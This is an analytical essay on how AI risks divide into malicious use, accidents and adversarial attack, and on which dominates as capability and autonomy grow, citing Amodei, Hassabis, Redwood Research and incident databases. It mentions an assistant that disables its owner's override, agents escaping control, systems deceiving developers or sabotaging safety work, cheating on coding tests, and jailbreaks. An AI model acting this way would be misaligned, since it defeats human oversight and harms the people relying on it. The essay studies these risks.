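# Malicious use, accidents and adversarial attack: which AI risk dominates, and when

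## The three classes of risk and the claim about their order

People who study the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) often sort them by how the harm comes about. Somebody may use an AI system to do harm (malicious use), a system may do harm that nobody wanted (accident risk), or an opponent may find a way to make a system fail (adversarial risk).

One common view is that malicious use is the largest risk while AI systems are capable but act mainly on instructions, and that accidents, meaning harm no person intended, become the largest risk once systems can act by themselves for long stretches.

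Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, gave the US Senate a forecast like this in 2023. Some researchers who worry most about the later danger also see one malicious use as pressing now. The forum article *Isn't the real concern that people will misuse AI?* names Daniel Kokotajlo, Nick Bostrom and Richard Ngo as researchers who work mainly on AI systems with unintended goals but still regard AI-enabled surveillance as one of the most salient near-term risks.

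Malicious use, which many authors call misuse, occurs when a person deliberately uses an AI system to cause harm. An everyday case is a man who clones a teenager's voice and calls her grandmother to ask for bail money, using voice software that works as its makers intended.

Accident risk is the risk that an AI system causes harm that no one intended. For example, a translation app might garble the dose on a medicine label, causing a patient to take too much.

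Adversarial risk is the risk of harm from an opponent choosing inputs or situations to make a model fail. For example, a spammer can get a message past a filter by spelling a suspicious word with odd characters. The filter was trained on ordinary spelling, so the odd spelling falls outside its training distribution (the range of inputs and situations covered in training), where its behaviour is less predictable.

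### Two kinds of accident

"Accident" covers two things that have little in common except that nobody intended them. A malfunction is an accident in which the system lacks the ability or reliability its task needs, as with the translation app. Loss of control is an accident in which a capable system pursues something its developers and users did not want and they fail to stop it in time. For example, an office assistant program told to keep its owner's calendar free of clashes might start declining her meetings. When she overrules it, it finds the setting that lets her do so and switches it off.

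Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, put both under "malfunctions" and call them reliability challenges and loss of control. Their definition of loss of control is stricter than the one above: a system must operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. If an agent (an AI system that takes many steps by itself with tools such as a browser) escaped its developers' control for a weekend before they shut it down, that would meet the definition above but not this one. They judged, from evidence published before December 2025, that the systems of the time lacked the capabilities for loss of control in this stricter sense.

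Greater capability reduces the risk from one kind of accident and raises the risk from the other. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a Google DeepMind paper on artificial general intelligence, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) separate "mistakes" from "misalignment". In a mistake, the system does not know that its output will do harm. Their example is an AI system that took a joke for advice and suggested using glue to hold the cheese on a pizza. Mistakes come from a lack of capability or information, so making the system more capable is a large part of the remedy. In misalignment, the system knowingly causes harm against its developer's intent, where "knowingly" broadly includes anything training has built into the system.

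The version of misalignment that worries them most requires three things. First, training has to reward something slightly different from what the developer wants, a mismatch they call very common. Second, the system has to carry a wrong goal into new situations and pursue it over a long horizon, which they rate anywhere from very unlikely to plausible. Third, the system has to be able to plan, an ability they think is very likely to arrive as capabilities grow.

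So "accidents come later" is plausible for loss of control, which weak systems cannot bring about, but it describes malfunctions poorly, since the weakest systems produce many of them. Malfunctions will not necessarily fade away, either. Their total harm is roughly the number of tasks times the failure rate times the harm per failure. If the failure rate halves while people hand over ten times as many tasks, there are five times as many failures. Shah and colleagues add that the harm per failure also grows as systems become agents, because their outputs act on the world directly. For instance, a medical agent that reads only the digital record will miss whatever the staff told each other in the corridor.

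### A sorting rule

Two questions are enough to sort most events. The first is whether a person intended the harm, which distinguishes malicious use from accidents. The second is whether an opponent chose the input or situation to make the system fail, which identifies adversarial risk. Intending a harm here means aiming at it, and merely foreseeing it is not enough. Four invented events show how the answers combine.

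| Event | Harm intended? | Opponent chose the input or situation? | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| A man clones a girl's voice and talks her grandmother out of $3,000 | Yes | No | Malicious use |
| Scheduling software drops a patient with a hyphenated surname from an operating list | No | No | Accident |
| A prankster puts a traffic cone on the bonnet of a driverless taxi, which stops dead and blocks an ambulance | No | Yes | Accident and adversarial |
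| A thief finds a wording that makes a bank's chatbot reset another customer's password, and empties the account | Yes | Yes | Malicious use and adversarial |

Adversarial risk overlaps with both of the other classes, and its overlap with malicious use is probably large. Developers add safeguards such as training, filters, monitoring and access rules to stop people from using their models for harm. A criminal who wants help from such a model often needs a jailbreak, an input that gets the model to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent. Such a case is both malicious use and an adversarial attack. The criminal may not need a jailbreak for an open-weight model, because anyone can download its files and run it without the developer's safeguards.

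The rule works better on individual harms than on whole incidents. If a fraudster uses an agent to steal from one firm and the agent also wrecks another firm's systems without being told to, the theft is malicious use and the damage is an accident. Shah and colleagues warn that their risk areas mix in the same way. For example, a misaligned system could recruit a malicious person to help it copy itself out of its developer's computers.

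### What "dominant" means

Calling a class of risk dominant means that it is the largest on some measure. At least four measures are in use: the number of events, the harm done so far, the expected harm (the size of each possible harm times its probability, added up), and the chance of a catastrophe. The table gives invented figures for one country. A catastrophe here is a single loss above $100 billion, and the two kinds of event that happened last year are expected to repeat at the same rate.

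| Kind of event | Events last year | Harm last year | Expected harm next year | Chance of catastrophe next year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voice-clone fraud (malicious use) | 1,000 | $10 million | $10 million | None |
| Errors in medical software (malfunction) | 50 | $100 million | $100 million | None |
| Saboteurs feed false readings to the AI system that balances the power grid (malicious use and adversarial) | 0 | $0 | $500 million (1 in 10 chance of $5 billion) | None |
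| An agent escapes its operator's control (loss of control) | 0 | $0 | $200 million (1 in 1,000 chance of $200 billion) | 1 in 1,000 |

A different row ranks highest in each column. A police force that counts cases would put fraud first, an insurer paying last year's claims would choose medical software, and someone who cares only about the worst outcomes would choose the escaped agent. They could all be right, and they could keep arguing without noticing that they agree about the facts.

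Real assessments split in a similar way. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) rates five areas of risk by evidence and severity. It reports many incidents and substantial actual harm for misuse and crime, and limited real-world exposure but severe potential consequences for catastrophic and existential risks. The catastrophic and existential area covers more than accidents, since it includes the spread of dangerous capabilities to people who might use them. Public counts of AI incidents are relevant to the first measure and, more loosely, the second, but they are little help in estimating the chance of something that has never happened.

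The claim about order divides AI development into phases, in each of which one class of risk is dominant. These phases are better defined by capability and autonomy than by dates, because in any given year some people rely on an old spam filter while others leave an agent to work unattended overnight, so the conditions for several phases can exist at once. The speed of progress is also uncertain. Shah and colleagues base their safety plans on the assumption that general capabilities will not leap far ahead of inputs such as computing power and research effort, but they deliberately assume no limit on how fast progress could be in calendar time.

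Capability and autonomy also help explain why the risks might come in a particular order. Capability limits what a person can do with a system, while autonomy determines how far the system can go before anyone checks. The same model can answer questions in a chat window or run all night with a company's passwords. In the chat window, it can be very useful to a criminal but has little chance of escaping human control. That is the best argument for malicious use coming first. It also implies that the length of this phase is partly a choice, because operators decide how much autonomy to grant. Phases may also begin at different times in different fields, because capabilities are what Bengio and colleagues call "jagged", strong on some hard tasks and weak on easier ones.

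Reducing one class of risk can increase another. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue that many current alignment techniques, which aim to make a system pursue the goals people give it, plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse. A system that reliably does what its user wants will also obey a user who wants something terrible. They think alignment without this side effect is possible in principle. If they are right about current techniques, reducing the risk of losing control of AI could prolong the period in which malicious use is the dominant risk.

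The claim has three rivals, which makes four orderings to compare:

1. Malicious use dominates first and accidents, in the form of loss of control, dominate later.
2. Accidents dominate first, because weak systems fail often and give criminals little help, and malicious use takes over as systems improve.
3. There is no fixed order, because the same gains in capability feed both at once.
4. Adversarial risk matters throughout, because opponents find ways to make models fail at every level of capability.

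The fourth can be true together with any of the others.

### Where the split came from, and two objections

Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) wrote in *Thinking About Risks From AI* that dividing risks into misuse and accidents had become "a prevailing approach in the field". They thought the division useful but too narrow, because it directs attention to the last step before the harm, where a person misused the technology or a system misbehaved, when the chain of causes is often much longer.

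Zwetsloot and Dafoe's historical example is the European railways before the First World War. On one prominent interpretation, which historians still debate, interlocking timetables forced governments into fast, all-or-nothing decisions about mobilisation, which helped to bring on the war and widen it. Nobody misused the trains, and they ran as intended. Zwetsloot and Dafoe call such risks structural. Changing the behaviour of any one person or organisation would barely change the level of risk. Their AI example is a system that tracks missiles and submarines so well that nuclear states no longer trust their ability to strike back, and feel pressed to escalate first in a crisis. The resulting war might not involve any AI system.

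They also find structural causes behind ordinary accidents. When an Uber self-driving car killed someone in early 2018, commentators blamed its vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for the emergency brake to prevent the crash. Engineers had turned that brake off because they feared that an oversensitive car would look bad beside its competitors, and they wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of closing the unit. The sorting rule correctly classifies this as an accident but leaves out most of why it happened. The cause matters for the order of the risks because competition that leads firms to cut corners can weaken safeguards against criminals and checks on systems that behave in unintended ways at the same time, in which case the risks from misuse and accidents would rise together.

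The second objection is about blame. In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, Krueger (2023) argued that neither word fits most existential risk from AI ("x-risk"). He expects reckless, negligent deployment by people who should have known better. He wrote that "accident" excuses them because it suggests the harm was unpredictable, and that "misuse" suggests someone set out to destroy the world. In his view almost nobody wants that, but people are selfish enough to accept some risk to everyone for a large gain to themselves.

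Much of the reply was about the word "accident". John Wentworth said he associates it with painfully obvious risks that nobody mitigated, as happens in industry. Rohin Shah, first author of the DeepMind paper, pointed to the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which people call accidents even though they blame Boeing. Steven Byrnes gave the example of a driver who shuts his eyes for 20 seconds on a dare and accidentally drives through the front door of an IKEA. Seb Farquhar thought the two sides were compatible and placed negligent harm between accident and misuse.

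Others defended the distinction. Byrnes said that newcomers tend to assume any talk of AI catastrophe is about bad people using AI, so people need a way to say that the builders did not want the outcome. Rob Bensinger drew the line at whether the developers intended the bad result. He would call it an accident if a would-be dictator lost control of his own AI, because what the dictator wanted would no longer matter.

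Krueger asked whether "intended" meant that the developers sought the outcome or only that they could predict it, and told Byrnes that "a known side-effect is not an accident". He conceded that "unintentional" would be a better term in most cases, but said he mainly objected to treating accident and misuse as a dichotomy. Byrnes agreed, at least for existential risk, because neither word fits well if two countries at war each set an AI to win and everyone dies in the crossfire.

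The replies seem stronger on the vocabulary. People do blame each other for accidents, and if "intend" means "aim at", negligent harm has a definite place in the sorting rule. The forum post *Proposal* even recommends "accident risk" as the standard name for the danger from unaligned AI, partly because society does not assume heavy machinery is safe just because its makers mean well. Krueger's point about the dichotomy still holds, because foreseeable accidents call for different remedies from unforeseeable ones, and the word "accident" alone does not distinguish them.

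Other divisions cover what this one leaves out; *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) lists at least seven. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) uses four categories, each with its own type of cause: malicious use (intentional), AI race (environmental or structural), organizational risks (accidental) and rogue AIs (internal to the systems). The competitive pressures Zwetsloot and Dafoe describe fit under AI race, and much of what Krueger calls negligence fits under organizational risks, alongside the Chernobyl and Challenger disasters. The scheme has no separate category for an opponent who makes a working system fail, but it places model theft under organizational risks, as a failure of the company that lost the model.

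## The 2023 Senate forecast that malicious use would come before loss of control

Amodei's Senate forecast put a date on the view that malicious use comes first. Amodei (2023), in *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, sorted the risks of AI into three buckets for a Judiciary subcommittee on 25 July 2023:

1. Short-term risks, which AI systems already posed or soon would. These included privacy, copyright, bias, factual errors, and misinformation or propaganda.
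2. Medium-term risks, two to three years away. By then, he thought, systems might be good enough at science and engineering for people to misuse them for large-scale destruction, particularly with biology.
3. Long-term risks, which grow as systems gain autonomy and act on the world directly. These are problems of control, and at the extreme a threat to humanity as a whole.

The written testimony gives no date for the third category, risks from truly autonomous models. At the hearing, Amodei said these risks were more than two to three years away, but might not be much more.

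The buckets do not match the classes of risk exactly. The first includes both malfunctions, such as factual errors, and malicious use, such as propaganda. On the third, Amodei wrote that highly autonomous systems "could also be misused or simply make catastrophic mistakes". He was therefore forecasting which severe danger would arrive first, not that malicious use would end when control problems began.

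Amodei told the senators that the medium term posed the most "alarming combination of imminence and severity", according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Amodei Warns US Senators of AI-Powered Weapons* (2023). That is a reason for legislators to deal with medium-term risks first, but he wasn't saying that misuse was the larger danger in the long run. He thought the long-term risks were too abstract and distant to make policy for directly, and suggested that work on nearer risks could serve as practice.

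The date came from a study and an extrapolation. Over six months, Anthropic and a group of biosecurity experts examined whether AI systems could fill in the difficult steps of producing a biological weapon, the ones that Google and textbooks don't cover. They found that the systems could fill in some steps, but "incompletely and unreliably". Amodei then asked what systems could do two to three years later. He wrote that multiplying the number of chips used in training, their speed, and the efficiency of the algorithms gives a rough measure of a system's power. By his figures, the number of chips was growing two- to fivefold a year, chip speed was doubling every one to two years, and efficiency was doubling every year. By this measure, power was growing roughly 6- to 20-fold a year, or 32- to 400-fold over two years.

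The forecast's weak step is the inference from that hundredfold increase to laboratory skill, because nobody can tell from the increase how many of the missing steps models will be able to fill in. Amodei described the biology findings only in very general terms, for obvious reasons, so outsiders could not check the starting point either. The forecast also applied only if developers failed to put appropriate safeguards in place, which makes it hard to score even though the two to three years ran out in July 2026. If no AI-assisted biological attack occurred, the reason could be that the safeguards worked, that the models were never good enough, or that nobody tried. The laboratory trials of AI help are better evidence on the biology.

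### Why a partly able model is enough for a malicious person

The argument that malicious use would come first does not depend on biology. A malicious person supplies the aim, and usually some of the skill, money and labor, so the model only has to fill the gaps. For example, a fraudster who wants to cheat pensioners in Germany may know how to pick victims and launder the money, but speak no German. A model can write the letters in German even if it could never run the fraud by itself.

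The person can also catch the model's mistakes. Suppose a plan has 50 steps and a model gets each one right 95% of the time (both numbers are invented). If the model works alone and one error ruins the plan, the plan succeeds about 8% of the time (0.95^50 ≈ 0.08). If a person notices each failed step and has the model retry it once, each step succeeds 99.75% of the time and the whole plan about 88% of the time.

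This depends on whether the person can recognise a failed step, which is easy when a program crashes but much harder with a cell culture. So people who already have some skill will probably benefit first.

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei thinks the people able to cause mass death and the people who want to are mostly different people. Someone who could release a plague probably has a doctorate, a stable personality and a promising career to lose, while the disturbed loner who would like to kill strangers usually lacks the skill or discipline. A capable enough model would give the loner the expert's ability.

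Amodei thinks the best objection is one he has rarely seen raised, that people who want to do harm may not use models to do it even if the models can help. A biological attack could infect the attacker, is hard to aim at chosen victims, and might take months of patient work. He thinks these deterrents are too weak to rely on, since one motivated attacker would be enough. But he also thinks attacks probably won't happen as soon as they become widely possible. If he is right, malicious use could be the larger risk by expected harm for years, even with few or no serious attacks.

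### Why loss of control needs more

For a serious loss of control, no person supplies the harmful aim or corrects the system's mistakes along the way. The system has to act alone, have access to something that matters, and do enough damage before anyone stops it. Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, breaks down how these conditions change with capability. Redwood Research's *Why do misalignment risks increase as AIs get more capable?* gives three reasons for the risk to rise:

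1. More capable systems are more likely to be badly misaligned, to the point of strategically deceiving their developers and working against them. The main cause is opaque reasoning, which people cannot read. The more of it a system can do, the easier it is for such a problem to escape notice and survive training.
2. People will use more capable systems more and give them more access. At present they mostly limit what an AI system can touch, and check its output where mistakes would be costly. Later they will probably let systems run on their own at massive scale, because that will be very productive.
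3. More capable systems can do more with the same access. They could quietly weaken computer security or spoil safety research while doing their ordinary jobs, and they would have a better chance of escaping. Taking over the world would be harder still, because an escaped system would have to out-compete humanity.

The reasons compound, so if each doubled the risk, the total would be eight times as large. Redwood Research offers rough guesses that assume the AI company makes no special effort against hidden misalignment. For systems that make AI research go three times as fast, the risk is about as bad as a 0.25% chance of AI takeover. The figure rises 20-fold, to about 5%, for systems that make it go ten times as fast, and another fivefold, to 25%, for systems just able to do all of it without people.

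These are one organisation's guesses, which it calls very uncertain, but the shape of the curve matters more here than the exact numbers. If the curve is roughly right, loss of control stays a small risk for a long time and then rises steeply. The view that malicious use comes first depends on that pattern.

But greater autonomy also helps criminals, since an agent that can work all night for an accounting firm can do the same for a gang. The argument gives good reasons to expect loss of control to start late, but it doesn't show that malicious use will then grow more slowly than loss of control.

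### When accidents would overtake malicious use

The numbers in this example are all invented. Suppose 200 groups worldwide can attempt a serious attack with AI's help. Each year 1% of them try, and 5% of the attempts succeed. That gives 200 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.1 successful attacks a year, or one a decade.

Meanwhile, agents work unsupervised for 1 million hours a year. Once every 10 million hours, an agent does something seriously harmful that nobody wanted, and monitoring stops half of these acts in time. That gives 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 serious accidents a year, or one every 20 years, which is half the rate for malicious use.

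The next year, the agents' hours grow eightfold and successful attacks double. What happens to the lead depends on what else changes:

| Situation | Attacks per year | Accidents per year | Which leads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.1 | 0.05 | Malicious use |
| Hours grow eightfold, attacks double | 0.2 | 0.4 | Accidents |
| The same, and monitoring stops three quarters of harmful acts | 0.2 | 0.2 | Neither |
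| Hours grow eightfold, attacks double, and the error rate falls eightfold | 0.2 | 0.05 | Malicious use |

Suppose monitoring stays the same while hours grow by a factor *h*, the error rate changes by a factor *e*, and successful attacks grow by a factor *m*. Accidents then lead when 0.05 × *h* × *e* > 0.1 × *m*, which simplifies to *h* × *e* > 2*m*. If hours grow eightfold and attacks double, malicious use stays ahead only if the error rate falls by more than half.

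The best reason to expect a crossover is that the number of groups that want to commit mass murder probably changes slowly, while the hours AI agents work can grow as fast as companies buy computing power. Amodei notes that the computers used to train a model can later run millions of copies of it. But businesses have a strong incentive to reduce errors, and a single malicious group can also run thousands of copies, so it isn't obvious which effect will be larger.

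The example also shows that we can learn little from one quiet year. If events arrive independently at the starting rates, the chance of a year with no attack and no accident is 86%. Even after accidents have become more frequent than attacks, at 0.4 a year against 0.2, that chance is still 55%. The table also shows only the number of events, not how much harm they do. If the average accident did more than twice as much harm as the average attack, accidents would already lead on expected harm at the starting point.

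### What Amodei and Hassabis say now

Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, makes the order of the risks look less clear than it did in his testimony. Fortune (2026) pointed out at the time that much of the text was not new, since he had been warning for years about biological weapons and AI escaping human control.

Amodei lists five risks: AI systems acting on their own aims, misuse for destruction, misuse for seizing power, economic disruption, and indirect effects. He examines all five for the same kind of system, "powerful AI". It would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, work by itself for days or weeks, and run in millions of copies. He thought it could be as little as one to two years away, though possibly much further.

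The 2023 forecast was that AI would gain scientific skill before greater autonomy. A "powerful AI" has both from the start. If development quickly reaches such systems, the period in which malicious use is the main risk could be very short.

Elsewhere in the essay, Amodei expects some fraction of models' unwanted behaviours to be destructive, first to individual people on a small scale and later perhaps to humanity, although he rejects the idea that misalignment is inevitable or even probable from first principles. He also worries more, "likely substantially more", about governments and other large organisations using AI to seize power than about small groups using it to destroy. That kind of malicious use would be most dangerous late, when the systems are strongest, so it could rival loss of control as the largest risk long after the danger from lone attackers had peaked.

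Amodei again put the risks in an explicit order in a later essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He wrote that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, had shown that the most advanced models pose very real cyber risks. He believed that biological risks "may soon follow" and that serious autonomy risks "may not be far behind".

This is the 2023 sequence, except that cyberattacks now come first and the risks arrive closer together. Amodei's policy advice changed in a similar way. In 2023 he wanted tests for national security misuse to have top priority, and said that tests "could" also measure whether autonomous systems can escape control. He now proposes mandatory outside testing for cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research, and gives none of the four priority.

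Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, names the same two dangers but is less definite about their order. In February 2025, in Axios' *Google's Hassabis warns of AI race's hazards* (2025), he asked how anyone could stop bad actors from repurposing general-purpose technology, then said that people would build powerful agentic systems because they are more useful. That June he told CNN that he worried about criminals using AI and about a lack of guardrails on autonomous models. Shibu (2025), in *The CEO of Google’s AI Initiative Is Worried About 2 Things*, quotes him calling both risks "important, challenging ones", without ranking them.

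His other remarks also suggest that malicious use would come before loss of control. In a December 2025 interview in Axios' *Transformative AI is coming, and so are the risks*, he said that AI-assisted attacks on energy and water systems were "probably almost already happening now", though perhaps not with very sophisticated AI. He put artificial general intelligence 5 to 10 years away. In early 2026, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Google DeepMind CEO Warns of AI Risks, Calls for Global Cooperation*, he said that as systems become more autonomous, they become more useful but also more likely to do things their designers did not intend.

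Hassabis is fairly hopeful about that danger. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, he called making AI systems technically safe "a very tractable problem if we have the time and space". He thought it would be much harder if separate projects were racing each other. In terms of the worked example, he expects the error rate to fall if developers get enough time, but he doubts they will get it.

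Both men run companies that sell AI models, so they know what the systems can do but also have a stake in how governments regulate them. Their agreement is weaker evidence than two independent forecasts, because they have discussed these risks with each other many times.

### What other researchers expect

Some kinds of malicious use may come before others. Martin's *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse*, a report for the Center on Long-Term Risk, sorts eight weapons technologies by when AI might make them more dangerous. Biological weapons and cyberattacks come first, because AI's contribution is mostly software, the potential damage is high, and they are becoming easier to get. Autonomous drones, automated military command and faster weapons research are in the middle. Advanced nuclear arms, nanoweapons and weapons in orbit come last.

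This is consistent with Amodei's forecast that malicious use comes first, but it suggests a different outcome later. If AI keeps making new weapons possible, the risk of malicious use will keep growing as AI becomes more autonomous, and accidents will become the dominant risk only if they overtake it.

Martin considers war the biggest of the threats he studies. He uses "misuse" for any catastrophe caused mainly by human decisions, which is broader than malicious use. His category would include a nuclear war that begins because an automated system miscalculates, which would count as an accident under the sorting rule. He rates the scenarios on scales of 1 to 10 and says the ratings reflect initial intuition rather than rigorous analysis.

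His report also summarises a survey of AI risk researchers by Clarke, Carlier and Schuett, which predates ChatGPT. The respondents divided probability among five scenarios and an "other" option. Going by the medians, about 60% went to three scenarios in which AI systems take over, and about 40% went to war, misuse and "other" combined, with "other" alone at 20%. So these researchers thought loss of control was the more likely route to an existential catastrophe.

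These estimates cover the chance of catastrophe but not its timing. Someone who expects many AI-assisted attacks followed by one AI takeover could give the same answers as someone who expects no attacks. The respondents also had little confidence in their estimates, with a median rating of 2 out of 7.

### What we should see under each ordering

Each of the four orderings would leave different traces.

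1. If malicious use dominates first and loss of control later, serious intended harm should appear while most systems still act only on instructions. Serious loss of control should appear where operators have given agents long unsupervised runs and wide access, so the lead should change earliest in fields that hand over the most autonomy. Finding it where people still check every step would count against this ordering.

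2. If accidents dominate first, there should be many serious failures by systems too weak to give criminals much help. There is also a second way for this ordering to be true. Developers run their strongest systems before anyone outside has them, perhaps with more access and fewer safeguards than customers will get. At each new level of capability, the first serious incidents should then happen inside AI companies, with malicious use of the same systems following their release. The 2026 break-ins by agents under test are an obvious place to look. A thief who stole an unreleased model could upset this pattern.

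3. If there is no fixed order because the classes feed each other, intended and unintended harm should turn up in the same events, and the two should rise together. Suppose a gang trains an agent to break into one hospital and spread through its network. The agent may learn to spread in general, and carry on into hospitals the gang never chose. Criminals are also unlikely to spend much effort on alignment, so they may lose control of a system that a careful company could manage.

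4. If adversarial risk matters throughout, opponents should keep finding inputs that make even the strongest models fail, and each fix should lead to new attacks. Success rates that fell close to zero as models improved would count against it. Amodei wrote in 2026 that "all models can be jailbroken", and Anthropic therefore runs a separate classifier to block output related to biological weapons.

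Some events would fit several orderings of the risks at once. In one of Martin's scenarios, hackers backed by a rogue state attack an enemy's financial system with a computer virus, which spreads through AI services around the world by exploiting their vulnerability to adversarial attack.

### Whether early accidents would tell us much

Some people think we can learn little about the largest danger from the early record. The book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues for halting the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. *Will there be warning shots?*, from the book's website, argues that a system a tenth of the way to superintelligence would not destroy a tenth of the planet. It also argues that a superintelligence that had escaped control would not make clumsy mistakes that let people shut it down in time, so any disaster that people survive and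 learn from would almost certainly involve a much weaker system.

So a small number of early accidents would prove little about the later risk. The writers also expect people to draw the wrong lesson from early malicious use. They suggest that if a terrorist killed huge numbers of people with an AI-designed disease, AI companies might say the real risk had always been AI in the wrong hands, and ask to develop it faster.

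The objection concerns the chance of catastrophe and is weaker on the other measures of dominance. It also depends on the disputed prediction that there will be no clear middle ground between harmless failures and fatal ones. Amodei expects destructive behaviour to start small, which implies some middle ground. Redwood Research expects serious misalignment to become plausible, with a probability above 5%, well before the overall risk is as bad as a 3% chance of takeover. That would give researchers time to find strong signs of trouble before most of the danger arrived. Redwood is less confident of this if systems keep reasoning in words that people can read, because misalignment might then become plausible only once systems are very capable and have wide access.

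The disagreement is partly about what counts as a warning sign. If Anyone Builds It lists several that have already appeared, including models that cheated on coding problems and models that tried to escape in laboratory tests. It argues that each sign was easy to dismiss as rare or contrived, and that people mostly did so.

The 2023 forecast is only weak evidence that malicious use will come before loss of control. The argument that loss of control requires more capability and autonomy is convincing. But the claim that accidents will later become the dominant risk depends on growth rates that Amodei did not estimate, and his more recent writing leaves little time between the two phases.

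## The public record of AI incidents, counted by intent

Amodei expected severe malicious use to come before loss of control. In the best-known public record of AI incidents, however, accidents seem to have come first and malicious use later.

The Responsible AI Collaborative maintains the AI Incident Database, a collection of news reports about harm involving AI. Anyone can submit a report. Editors review the submissions and merge reports of the same event into one numbered incident, so a crash that fifty newspapers cover counts once. By 21 September 2026, the incident numbers on the page *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database* had reached 1697. Incident 1697 concerns a former police officer in Costa Mesa, California, who reportedly used a network of licence-plate readers to track a woman he was seeing and her romantic partners.

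The database has no single classification of its own. It hosts several, and as *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) points out, some sort incidents by why they happened and others by what harm they did. The AI Incident Tracker, a project at MIT, uses both kinds. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*, a language model reads the raw reports on each incident and assigns the labels. Four of them matter here:

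- Intent: whether the outcome was an expected or unexpected result of pursuing a goal.
- Entity: whether a human or an AI system was the main cause.
- Domain: one of seven broad areas, which divide into 24 subdomains. "Malicious actors" and "AI system safety, failures and limitations" are the two largest.
- Severity: a rating in each of 13 categories of harm.

The police officer's case would presumably come out as intentional, human-caused and in the malicious actors domain.

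"Intentional" is a broader label than malicious use. The AI Incident Database's *MIT* page defines it as any harm that is an expected outcome of pursuing a goal, so it could include a company that knowingly sells a biased hiring tool to save money. The sorting rule would not count that as malicious use, because the company foresaw the harm but did not aim at it. The malicious actors domain is closer to malicious use, though it also includes students who use AI to plagiarise.

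### Malfunctions first, then fraud

The intentional share of incidents rose every year from 2021 to 2025, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's page as it stood on 24 November 2026. Over the same period, the share from lack of capability or robustness fell. Three sets of labels show how the totals shifted:

| Labels | Incidents | Intentional | Malicious actors | System failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
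| Earlier set | 988 | 42% | 29% | 26% |
| Copy of 12 August 2026 | About 1,220 | 51% | 35% | 22% |
| Copies of November 2026 | About 1,600 | About half | Largest domain | Second largest |

The second total is an estimate. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Risk Classification Overview* lists 426 malicious incidents, 35% of the total, which implies about 1,220 incidents overall. It also attributes 57% of the incidents reported in 2025 to malicious actors.

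In the earlier set, the largest subdomain was lack of capability or robustness, with 253 incidents, ahead of fraud, scams and targeted manipulation with 193. In the August copy, fraud had reached 329, more than all system failures together. The systems involved also changed. *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (Booth, 2026) reports that driverless cars, facial recognition and content moderation were among the systems cited most often before 2023. Since then, incidents linked to deepfake video have outnumbered all three combined.

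By number of reported events, malfunctions were more common at first, and malicious use later overtook them. This matches the second of the four orderings, and the explanation for that ordering also fits. A car's failure to see a cyclist results from weak AI, while a convincing fake of someone's daughter requires a fairly good generator.

But the number of malfunctions has probably not fallen. By Booth's figures, reports of incidents rose 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, or 2.25-fold in total, so a category's share would have to drop by more than half before its number of incidents fell. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, pooled three databases and examined 1,901 incidents involving companies that file with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Among these, system failures rose from 92 in 2016–19 to 378 in 2024–26, though that category also includes false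 information and attacks on AI systems.

The tracker's written findings give no separate share for 2026. The closest figures come from *AI Hacking Incidents*, a website that counts published reports of cyberattacks in which the attackers used AI or credibly may have. It lists 80 attacks in 2025 and 177 in 2026 up to 17 November. AI reportedly did some of the attack work itself in 13 of the 2025 attacks and 79 of the 2026 attacks, which supports the point that autonomy helps criminals too. These counts suggest that malicious use was still growing, but they can't show whether it grew faster than accidents.

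### Does the conflict with the forecast remain?

Most of the conflict disappears when malfunctions and loss of control are counted separately. Of the 988 incidents in the set, 261 were system failures, and 253 of those were classified as lack of capability or robustness. That leaves at most eight for all other system failures, including AI systems that pursue their own goals against people's wishes. On 28 June 2026, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Timeline* still put the "overwhelming majority" of system failures under lack of capability or robustness.

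The early accidents were therefore nearly all malfunctions, while Amodei's forecast was about loss of control. The two are compatible if malfunctions dominate first, then malicious use, then loss of control. But the database has too few cases of loss of control to show whether the last shift is happening.

The incident record is also a poor test of the forecast's first half. Amodei was worried about misuse for large-scale destruction, but 329 of the 426 malicious incidents were fraud, scams or targeted manipulation. The other 97 covered everything else, including disinformation, surveillance, cyberattacks and weapons. We can learn very little from the number of scams about when somebody will use AI to build a biological weapon.

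### Ranking by severity

Ranking the classes by severity could change their order. Anyone can filter the tracker's charts by severity and intent together, but its written findings do not cover which class did more harm. Cybernews separately counted 346 incidents in the database for 2025, according to Voice&Data's *What ChatGPT's presence in AI incident reports signals for safety*. Of these, 132 were fraud and 37 involved unsafe or violent content, including cases linked to self-harm and violent crime. The second group was smaller but had some of the most severe consequences.

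The 37 cases of unsafe content did more total harm than the 132 frauds if they were, on average, more than 3.6 times as harmful. That seems quite likely to me, since the frauds that Voice&Data describes cost victims between $15,000 and about £500,000, and some of the unsafe-content cases involve deaths. But this is not a clean comparison of accidents with malicious use, because some users deliberately pushed a chatbot into producing violent instructions, and in the best-known suicide case OpenAI denies that its chatbot contributed.

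Most of the unsafe-content cases that are accidents look like malfunctions. A chatbot that fails a distressed user may do great harm without escaping anyone's control. Ranking by severity might therefore put accidents back in the lead for 2025, but they would not support the first ordering, because most of them don't seem to involve a loss of control.

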